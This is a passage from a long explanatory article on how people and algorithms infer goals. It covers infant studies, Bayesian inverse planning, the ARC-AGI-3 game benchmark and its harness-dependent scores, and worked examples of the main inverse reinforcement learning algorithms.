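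Copying could not have produced this behaviour, because the man never showed the infants a successful action. An infant who imitated him would have bumped into the cabinet. The infants had to infer the goal from a failed attempt. But they had cues besides his movements, since his face stayed neutral in the control versions and his gaze showed what he was interested in.

Three young chimpanzees raised by people took similar tests. All three fetched objects that a familiar carer was reaching for, but they did not reliably help with closed doors or misplaced books. An outstretched arm is probably the easiest sign of a goal to read. The chimpanzees may not have understood the other goals, or they may have understood them and not helped. The same is true of the infants in the four situations where they did not help.

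### Planning in reverse

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical account of how people infer goals. They called it inverse planning. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. A spectator has the actions and wants the goal, and can get from one to the other with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability the spectator gave the goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would take those actions.

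To find the likelihood, the spectator imagines having the goal and works out how good each available action would be. The spectator then uses the formula for a noisily rational demonstrator to turn these values into the probability of each step the person took, and multiplies those probabilities together. The spectator repeats this for every other goal that seems possible, multiplies each likelihood by that goal's prior, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

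This accounts for the jumping circle quite well. When there is a barrier, a circle that wants to reach the other one would be expected to jump. Without a barrier, the same goal makes a jump unlikely, so the jump is evidence for other explanations, such as that the circle likes jumping or moves at random. An infant in the control group would then have no firm expectation about what the circle would do next, and would look equally long at both endings. The formula also partly answers Premack and Premack's objection, because a noisily rational agent can have a goal and still pursue it badly.

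The reach in Woodward's display is equally likely whether the person wanted the bear or disliked the ball, so inverse planning can distinguish the two goals only through the prior. Researchers who assume she wanted the bear are relying on a prior of their own.

Baker and colleagues tested the theory on adults, who watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several marked places it was heading for. The theory predicted their judgements well. Reviewers of *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) called the theory's predictions "very strong and accurate" in the published peer review. But people only had to choose among a few marked goals. The match with their ratings also doesn't prove that people carry out the theory's calculation, since a quicker method could give similar answers.

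### Copying or inferring

Collette and colleagues tried to separate inference from imitation in an experiment. Participants first ranked ten foods. They then watched another person choose between pairs of foods, and afterwards every participant could correctly state that person's order of preference. One of the people they watched had tastes similar to their own and another had very different tastes. Participants believed these people were real, but both were computer programs with names and video footage.

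In the main task, participants lay in a brain scanner and watched each of these agents choose between three slot machines. Each machine dispensed the same three foods, but with different probabilities. The agent saw which food came out, but the participants never did. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine themselves, knowing that one of these choices would decide which food they received at the end.

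Copying the agent works well if it shares the participant's tastes, but leads to the participant's least favourite food if its tastes are opposite. Even so, participants chose their own best machine about equally often in both cases. They did somewhat worse overall when the agent's tastes were different, choosing the worst machine more often and the middle one less.

A cleverer imitator could learn how often the agent picks each machine and then reverse the order. Collette and colleagues tested such a model, but inverse reinforcement learning described the choices of almost every participant better. The difference came mainly from the middle machine. Reversing the order keeps that machine in the middle, whatever the person's tastes. Someone who has worked out which foods the machines give can also consider how much they like their second-favourite food compared with their favourite. Participants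 differed widely in how often they chose the middle machine, and inverse reinforcement learning could account for these differences.

The inverse model may have succeeded partly because its adjustable parameters can absorb differences in taste as well as differences in learning. It was also a simplified model, because the researchers judged the full Bayesian calculation, which considers every possible sequence of hidden payouts, too complex to compute in practice.

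The brain scans gave some independent support. While participants watched, activity in part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose and fell with the chosen machine's value to the agent, even when the agent's tastes were the opposite of the participant's. The researchers found no region that tracked its value to the participant. Activity in a second area, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, tracked how much each choice should have changed the participant's beliefs about the machine. No region's activity matched the imitation model's learning signal at the same statistical threshold. These correlations don't establish that either region performs the inference, but they are hard to explain if people were simply copying.

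Collette and colleagues use "inverse reinforcement learning" in a slightly unusual sense, because participants already knew what the agent wanted by the time the slot machines appeared and had to infer where to find it. The first stage, in which they learned the agent's tastes from its choices, is closer to inferring a reward function. It was also much easier, because someone who picks crisps over raisins reveals a preference with no plan to interpret.

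The participants inferred values without adopting them, since they used the choices of a person with opposite tastes to get the food they themselves liked.

### Predicting a beginner's next move

Inverse planning depends on an accurate idea of how people pursue goals. A spectator who expects beginners to play like experts will misread their goals. For example, if a beginner fails to block an opponent's winning line, the spectator may think the beginner wanted to lose.

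Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, studied how more than 1,000 people think about games that are new to them. The researchers designed 121 board games in the style of noughts and crosses, with different boards and rules. In one, a player needs four in a row on a ten-by-ten board, and in another the first to make a row loses.

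The "Intuitive Gamer" model looks only one move ahead. It scores each possible move for extending the player's own line, for blocking the opponent's line and for being near the centre of the board. It then adds the three scores and chooses a move with the same formula as a noisily rational agent. To judge a whole game, the model plays about six quick matches against itself.

This simple model imitates beginners surprisingly well. When 238 people estimated who would win games they had only read about, it accounted for 81% of the variation in their average estimates, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A more expert model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for 66%. Another 302 people made 9,892 moves playing some of the games against each other. On average, the simple model gave their moves about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did.

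In the condition closest to watching someone play Frostbite, the researchers recruited 314 people to watch videos of matches between beginners, at two seconds a move, and kept the data from 304. Each video stopped three times, and the viewer had five clicks to spread over the squares where the player should move next. The researchers compared these clicks with the models' predictions on 249 boards from 21 games, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The expert model was 0.15 further from the viewers than the simple model was. A model that moved at random was only 0.09 further than the simple model, so it matched the viewers better than the expert model did. The expert model's predictions tended to be too concentrated on a few clever moves, whereas viewers usually considered several reasonable ones.

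All the viewers had read the rules before the video began, so they knew the goal and had to work out the moves. The researchers also asked where the player *should* go, which is not quite the same as where the player *would* go. The experiment therefore did not directly test whether people can infer the goal of an unfamiliar game. But it gives a better idea of the likelihood function a human spectator might use, and suggests that people expect others to look about one move ahead. Inverse planning would then also take much less computation, since the spectator wouldn't need to search deeply for every possible goal.

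### What spectators already know

Tsividis and colleagues believe that people learn games quickly mainly because of very general knowledge, such as that objects hold together and have discoverable properties. They give little weight to knowing what a fish or a bird is, because blurring the animals in Frostbite did not lower people's scores. A bird in the game can push the player along, which nobody would guess from real birds. But the water, the ice floes and the igloo were still easy to recognise after the blurring, and the igloo is the main clue to the goal. Anyone who has seen a half-built house can guess that somebody means to finish it. We would have learned more about this kind of knowledge if the igloo had also been unrecognisable.

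People also have some knowledge of agents, and *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) describes two accounts of where infants get it. One is that infants understand other people's actions through their own experience of moving. The other is that they rely on visible cues, such as whether a thing moves by itself or reaches the same end by different routes. Woo's work on reaching gives some support to the second account, because it finds that infants can infer the goals of reaches they cannot yet make. The two accounts are compatible, and many researchers now accept that both experience and visible cues contribute.

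Finally, people expect some goals more than others. Premack and Premack propose that three kinds stand out for infants: reaching or avoiding another agent, overcoming gravity, and escaping from confinement. Many video games use these goals, perhaps because their designers have the same expectations as their players. Such expectations matter less in an experiment with two toys or three foods, where there are few possible goals. In an unfamiliar game, the number of possible goals is practically unlimited, and a spectator has to ignore nearly all of them before the first move.

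The same expectations can mislead people. Both the simple model and the expert model matched people's predictions less well in games where completing a row means losing. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may find these games unfamiliar or harder to calculate. Those viewers had read the rules, but someone who hadn't would probably mistake the first few moves for poor play in ordinary noughts and crosses.

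## Playing games without being told the goal: people and AI models

The people who watched a video of Frostbite could learn from someone else's play, and the Atari programs received the score. A player who opens an unfamiliar game with no score, no manual and nobody to watch can only press buttons and see what changes. Researchers have tested people and AI models under these conditions.

### A key, a door and some coloured blocks

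*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform game built to resemble Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door, which ends the game and earns the only reward. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not tell them what they had to do to finish.

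Players took 1.8 minutes on average with the original pictures. The researchers then redrew the game to hide different kinds of clue, without changing its rules or layout. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| What players saw | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| A patterned background that hid platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
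| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream instead of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| A patterned background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All object clues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

These times reflect more than the difficulty of finding the goal. Plain blocks also hid the dangers, and players died more than three times as often. With the patterned background, players could still see the key and the door and guess the goal from them, but they had trouble seeing where they could stand. They took about as long as the players who saw plain blocks.

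The order in which people reached the key and the door is more direct evidence. Nearly everyone reached the key first with the original pictures, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks. Players who saw the blocks also took longer to get to the door after picking up the key, even as a share of their total playing time. So people had mostly inferred the reward from what they already knew about keys and doors, before the game gave them any evidence of it.

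Frostbite players did just as well with the animals blurred, but they could still see the igloo and had a score to guide them.

Even a meaningless block helps players a little, because it looks like something worth visiting. When the researchers covered the platforms with decoy blocks, the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. With all object clues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The true average for that version is probably above 20 minutes, since the people who gave up would presumably have taken longer.

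To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, with a bonus for curiosity, on a smaller game. Hiding the objects' meanings made no significant difference to the program, nor did adding decoys or hiding the platforms. It took about twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network had a built-in tendency to treat similar shapes similarly.

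The program was still far slower than people. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the original pictures and 6,500 after the redrawing, while the program needed about 4 million either way. People therefore lost only a small part of their advantage when the pictures were redrawn.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation launched 135 small games to test whether AI models can learn unfamiliar tasks. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private to make it harder for developers to train models on them.

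ARC-AGI-3's designers left out many of the clues that Dubey and colleagues had hidden. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also keep the games' names secret, because a name might hint at the goal. Players can still use basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. A game might well contain an object that works like a key but doesn't look like one.

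Neither people nor models receive any rules. The instructions tell the models that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a model receives only the new picture, as text, and the current level number after each action. An increase in that number shows that the model has done the right thing.

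Each game has at least six levels, and the first is deliberately easy. In one game, random moves win the first level about once in 355 attempts. Winning the first level gives players an example of success to learn from before the harder levels, which combine several rules. Players therefore probably do much of the work of finding the goal early in a game.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

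The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level that the model completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for the testers who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing. Beating the baseline earns a little extra, up to a limit. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

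This scoring penalises a model that tries everything. But it combines the effort of finding the goal, learning what the buttons do and planning a route. It includes no measure like the count of people who reached the key before the door.

### From under 1% to 100%

The leading models did very badly at first. At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. In a six-level game, completing only the first level as efficiently as the human baseline earns 1/21 of the score, or 4.8%, so the models must have failed even the easy first level of most games or taken far too many actions to complete it. Their immediate successors also did badly, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

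Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. GPT-6 Astra followed less than six weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model receives at each turn.

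| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The highest scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one figure for each model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) provides the scores with the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads.

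Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase for two months.

Unlike the best models, some language models released in 2026 are still poor at these games. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10.1%, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4%.

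### What a model remembers between moves

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends the earlier material back to it. When OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, though it kept the model's past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 pictures at most.

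This is a serious handicap for anyone trying to work out a goal. If a player pushes a block against a wall to find out whether matching colours open a gap, the result is useful only if the player remembers what they were testing. A person would be in a similar position if they lost their memory after every move and had to rely on a notebook.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long record instead of losing its start. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

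Since September, ARC Prize has reported results with both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness "carries forward model-selected notes", while the adapter preserves the reasoning itself and condenses long conversations. The choice between them affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than any change in reasoning effort did. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort.

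The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. It gives the model no information about the goal. The standard harness is a harder test, because the model must select what to write down before it is clear what will matter. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions too.

Some harnesses do give the model extra help. Researchers at Duke University designed one for Opus 4.6 using three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such harnesses work when their designers' strategy happens to suit the game, so it keeps their results off its official leaderboard.

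### Guessing and checking

A program can win some of these levels without knowing the goal. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and explored as widely as it could, essentially trying every such action until the level ended. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%.

The stronger systems form hypotheses and test them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that uses the open-source model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which it has rejected. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition that banned internet access and limited computing power. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026)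 describes a system in which models write each game's rules as a working program, compare its predictions with what has happened in the game, correct it, and use it to plan.

Both systems were built for ARC-AGI-3, so people had already decided how the model should go about the problem. GPT-6 Astra developed a similar approach with much less guidance. In its notes, it kept track of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, using a shorthand it invented for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the 8 and the 10 stood for coloured parts of a mechanism.

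The best evidence that Astra worked out the goals, rather than stumbling on them, is how few actions it took. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Blind search would need far more. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games.

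Practice on similar games might explain part of this. The foundation suspects that models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its first two tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning without having been given it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful but does not rule it out. People also bring experience of other games. Dubey and colleagues mention that people expect moving up and to the right to usually mean progress.

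### When the game confirms the goal

ARC-AGI-3 makes it unusually easy to check a guess about the goal. Once the player has made every move the guess calls for, either the level ends or the guess is wrong or incomplete. The rules are also fixed, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation. ARC Prize itself says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

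A person's aims rarely come with such a signal. A robot cooking eggs for someone could try a hundred recipes, and nothing that happened in the kitchen would show which one the person wanted. It would have to ask, or learn from what the person does. A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure how well it would do this, because the games have no demonstrator to watch and nobody whose wishes matter. The designer's intention affects the game only through the winning condition in the code, which a model can discover without thinking about the designer.

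Even a clear signal can confirm a wrong guess about the goal. Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed at once that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Nothing on the screen suggested that there was anything else to find. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

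## How inverse reinforcement learning algorithms work

In ARC-AGI-3, the end of a level can confirm a guess about the goal. An IRL algorithm gets no such signal, and usually many different rewards explain the recorded moves equally well. The main algorithms differ in what they assume about the demonstrator and in how they choose among those rewards. Both differences show up in a game with a single decision.

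### A coin, a key and a fork in the path

A player stands at a fork. The left path leads to a coin and the right path to a key, and the game ends at either one. A spectator doesn't know whether the player's goal is the coin or the key. If it is the coin, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 0. If it is the key, the values are reversed.

Suppose the player is noisily rational with β = 1. A player who wants the coin then goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a player who wants the key goes left with probability 0.12. If the spectator starts with even odds and sees one move left, Bayes' rule gives

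P(coin | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

A second move left raises the coin's probability to 0.98. Each move left multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by e², about 7.4, so repeated moves soon correct a bad starting guess. A spectator who first thought the key ten times as likely as the coin would give the coin a probability of 0.42 after one move, 0.85 after two and 0.98 after three.

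A third possibility is that the player simply likes going left. Left is then worth 2 and right is worth 0, so every move left is exactly as likely as it is for a player who wants the coin. If the spectator starts with equal probabilities for all three possibilities, two moves left reduce the probability that the player wants the key to 0.01 and leave the other two at 0.50 each. Those two would remain equally likely even after a thousand more moves. If the spectator had instead started out thinking the coin nine times as likely as the liking for going left, they would still think so at the end, solely because of the prior.

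If the two objects are swapped and the player now goes right, towards the coin, the probability of "coin" rises to 0.88 and the probability of "likes going left" falls to 0.12. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can distinguish between reward functions. But demonstrations often come from a single environment, and then the algorithm needs some other way to choose.

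### Ng and Russell's linear program

The simplest of Ng and Russell's algorithms from 2000 assumes that the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's whole policy, and that every move in it is optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads on average to a more valuable next state. The Gradient gives this condition in matrix form. If a₁ stands for the demonstrator's action in each state and a for any alternative, then

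(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ adds up the discounted future rewards, which gives the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying by the first bracket then compares the values of the next states the two actions lead to.

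The unknown rewards enter this condition only through multiplication by known numbers and addition. That makes it a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve quickly even for a large number of states. It doesn't determine the reward, though. For a player who always goes left at the fork, the condition reduces to

R(coin) ≥ R(key)

A reward of 2 for the coin and 0 for the key satisfies this, and so does a reward of 0 for the coin and −2 for the key. The second describes a player who is avoiding the key, much as the person in Woodward's experiment might have been avoiding the ball. A reward of 0 for both also satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal.

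*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes "natural heuristics" for choosing among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. The method chooses the reward that makes the demonstrator's action better than the next-best one by the largest total margin. The size of the rewards has to be limited, because doubling them would otherwise double the margin. The method also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

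With a limit of 2 in either direction, the program for the fork maximises

R(coin) − R(key) − λ(|R(coin)| + |R(key)|)

If λ is below 1, the inferred reward is 2 for the coin and −2 for the key. If λ is above 1, it is 0 for both. From the same moves, the program therefore infers either that the player loves the coin and hates the key or that the player doesn't care about either, depending on a number the engineer chose. Allowing only rewards from 0 to 2 would give a third answer for those moves, 2 for the coin and 0 for the key.

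The assumption of perfect play is a bigger problem in practice. If a player goes left 88 times in 100 and right 12 times, both moves can be optimal only if the coin and the key have equal rewards. Ng and Russell devised a method for recorded games in which the full policy is unknown. It alternates between adjusting the reward and computing the best policy for that reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this method not very practical, but an important first step.

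### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the alternation but gave up the aim of finding the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another might record a collision. The feature weights, w, are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the average totals of each feature it accumulates, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is w · μ(π), the sum of these totals after each is multiplied by its weight.

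It follows that a learner whose totals match the demonstrator's does exactly as well as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. If the distance between the two sets of totals is at most ε, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the values differ by at most ε. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
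2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In a simpler version, step 2 sets the weights to the difference between the demonstrator's totals and the closest approximation found so far.

With two features, reaching the coin and reaching the key, the player who goes left in 88 games out of 100 has totals of 0.88 and 0.12. If the simpler version starts with the policy "always right", whose totals are 0 and 1, the differences are 0.88 and −0.88. Using these as weights rewards the coin and penalises the key, so the best policy is "always left". Choosing "always left" in 88% of games and "always right" in the rest matches the player's totals exactly, and the algorithm stops. The remaining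 difference is zero, so the last weights it computes are 0 for both features. The algorithm has reproduced the player's behaviour, including the 12% of moves that were presumably mistakes, but its final reward is the same for every policy and so doesn't explain that behaviour.

An engineer who looked through the list of policies could instead choose "always left", which would do better than the player if the coin is the goal. Abbeel and Ng suggest this kind of inspection, and they used it in a simulated driving experiment. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm used 15 features, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. For a careful style, the weights behind the chosen policy were −0.077 for collisions and 0.032 for the right lane. For a style that involved hitting as many cars as possible, the weight for collisions was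 0.234. The signs of these weights are sensible, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

The features also affect how many demonstrations the algorithm needs. In Abbeel and Ng's proof, the number guaranteed to be enough grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. They tested the algorithm on a board of 16,384 squares divided into 64 blocks, with one feature for each block. It learned from fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which blocks carried a reward, so choosing the features is a way of giving it information about the reward.

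### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir took a different approach in 2007, which was to avoid choosing a single reward. Their method, Bayesian IRL, extends the spectator's calculation at the fork from two or three hypotheses to every possible list of rewards:

P(R | moves) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is the prior, and each later factor comes from the formula for a noisily rational demonstrator. The observer needs only some recorded moves, which may include mistakes. The method assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy and isn't still exploring or learning.

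The PolicyWalk algorithm samples possible rewards because it can't check them all. It starts from a random reward and computes the best policy for it. It then makes a small random change to the reward and compares how probable the new and old rewards are given the observed moves. If the new one is more probable, the algorithm moves to it. If it is half as probable, the algorithm moves to it half the time. After enough steps, the algorithm has visited rewards roughly in proportion to their probabilities.

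An agent that has to act on this sample can use the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average also has the smallest expected loss across all the rewards in the distribution. After one move left at the fork, if the coin and the key are the only candidate goals, the average reward is 1.76 for the coin and 0.24 for the key, so the agent should go left. Now suppose the third hypothesis is included, and the agent sees two moves to the left and then has to play with the objects swapped. Going left, towards the key, has an average value of 1.01, and going right has 0.99. These averages give the agent almost no reason to prefer either path, because the two remaining explanations imply opposite moves. The full distribution shows this conflict, so an agent with access to it could ask which explanation is correct.

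Engineers can use the prior to encode what they already know about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Laplacian prior (a sharp peak at zero) when most states probably don't matter, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range when a few states are probably goals. For adventure games, where an agent collects treasure in a dungeon, they used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. For instance, picking up the treasure is worth the same whether or not a door is locked. In games generated to test this prior, they recovered the rewards significantly better with it than with uniform and Gaussian priors.

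They also prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The penalty used to get a single answer is therefore equivalent to a belief that most states have little or no reward. An engineer who uses the program assumes this, whether or not it is true of the demonstrator.

Under a uniform prior, PolicyWalk is guaranteed to produce a representative sample in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Ramachandran and Amir argue that this is harmless, since the rewards can be scaled up afterwards. But with β fixed, a demonstrator with tiny rewards acts almost at random, so the proof covers cases in which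 the demonstrator's moves carry little information about the reward.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching and dealt with an ambiguity that Abbeel and Ng had left open. Many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals as an imperfect demonstrator. Some of them favour certain paths for no reason connected with the features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the totals. When actions have certain outcomes, this leads to

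P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is noisily rational about whole paths.

To find the weights, the algorithm repeats three steps. First, it works backwards from the possible ends of the path to find the probability of each action in each state. Then it works forwards from the start to find how often a demonstrator acting with those probabilities would visit each state. Finally, it raises the weight of each feature that the real demonstrator accumulated more of than the modelled one, and lowers the others, in proportion to the difference. In environments without chance, these updates always lead towards the same best fit.

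At the fork, the weights start at zero, so the model goes left half the time. The real player reached the coin in 88% of games, so the algorithm raises the coin's weight and lowers the key's until the model also goes left 88% of the time. The weights are then 1 for the coin and −1 for the key. Unlike the final weights from feature matching, these explain the player's behaviour, and the gap of 2 between them is correct if the coin was the goal. They differ from the original 2 and 0, but adding the same amount to both weights makes no difference at this fork.

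The inferred reward still depends on the features. This model could not represent the habit of going left because no feature recorded direction. If the engineer adds one, its total always equals the coin's, so the two weights rise together and the reward is split between them. The four models in this table all started with weights of zero and match the original hundred games perfectly, but they predict different behaviour after the objects swap places.

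| Features | Learned weights | Predicted chance of going right, to the coin, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, key | coin 1, key −1 | 88% |
| Coin, key, left | coin 0.66, left 0.66, key −0.66 | 66% |
| Coin, key, left, right | coin 0.5, left 0.5, key −0.5, right −0.5 | 50% |
| Left, right | left 1, right −1 | 12% |

An engineer might easily add "left" and forget "right", or the reverse, without thinking of this as a claim about the player. Doing so changes the prediction by 16 percentage points.

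### Choosing moves or choosing paths

Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy use almost the same formula, but Bayesian IRL applies it to each move and maximum entropy applies it to whole routes, so they can infer different rewards from the same behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two points. Suppose the right-hand path at the fork splits in two further on, and all three routes lead to identical coins. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, left and right are equally good moves, so the player takes the left-hand route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, the player takes each route a third of the time.

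If a real player goes left half the time, Ramachandran and Amir's method infers no preference, while maximum entropy infers that the left-hand route is better by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Ziebart and colleagues criticise the move-by-move model for penalising a route just because it has a branch on the way. Their maximum entropy model predicted taxi drivers' routes better, but it isn't always more natural. If the two right-hand routes differ only in which side of a tree they pass, counting them as separate options seems wrong. Counting them separately makes more sense if they are different roads, each with its own shops and views that the observer can't see, because a player then has more chance of finding something to like on the right.

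The 2008 method is also inaccurate when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the left path always gives a reward of 2, and the right path gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both are worth 2 on average. The method exponentiates the rewards before averaging them, which gives e² = 7.4 for the left and (e⁴ + e⁰)/2 = 27.8 for the right. It therefore predicts that a player who is indifferent to risk will go right 79% of the time, and it would wrongly infer that a player who went left half the time was cautious.

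Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the player's choices, not the randomness of the world. The prediction for this fork is then 50%. Rawat and Rust show that the corrected model is mathematically almost the same as the economists' model of people with hidden rewards from the 1980s.

### Adversarial methods

All the versions above need someone to list the features, which is hard when the state is a camera image. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even putting a peg in a hole has a complicated reward if the robot works from pixels. Later methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn its own features. Many train this network against a second one.

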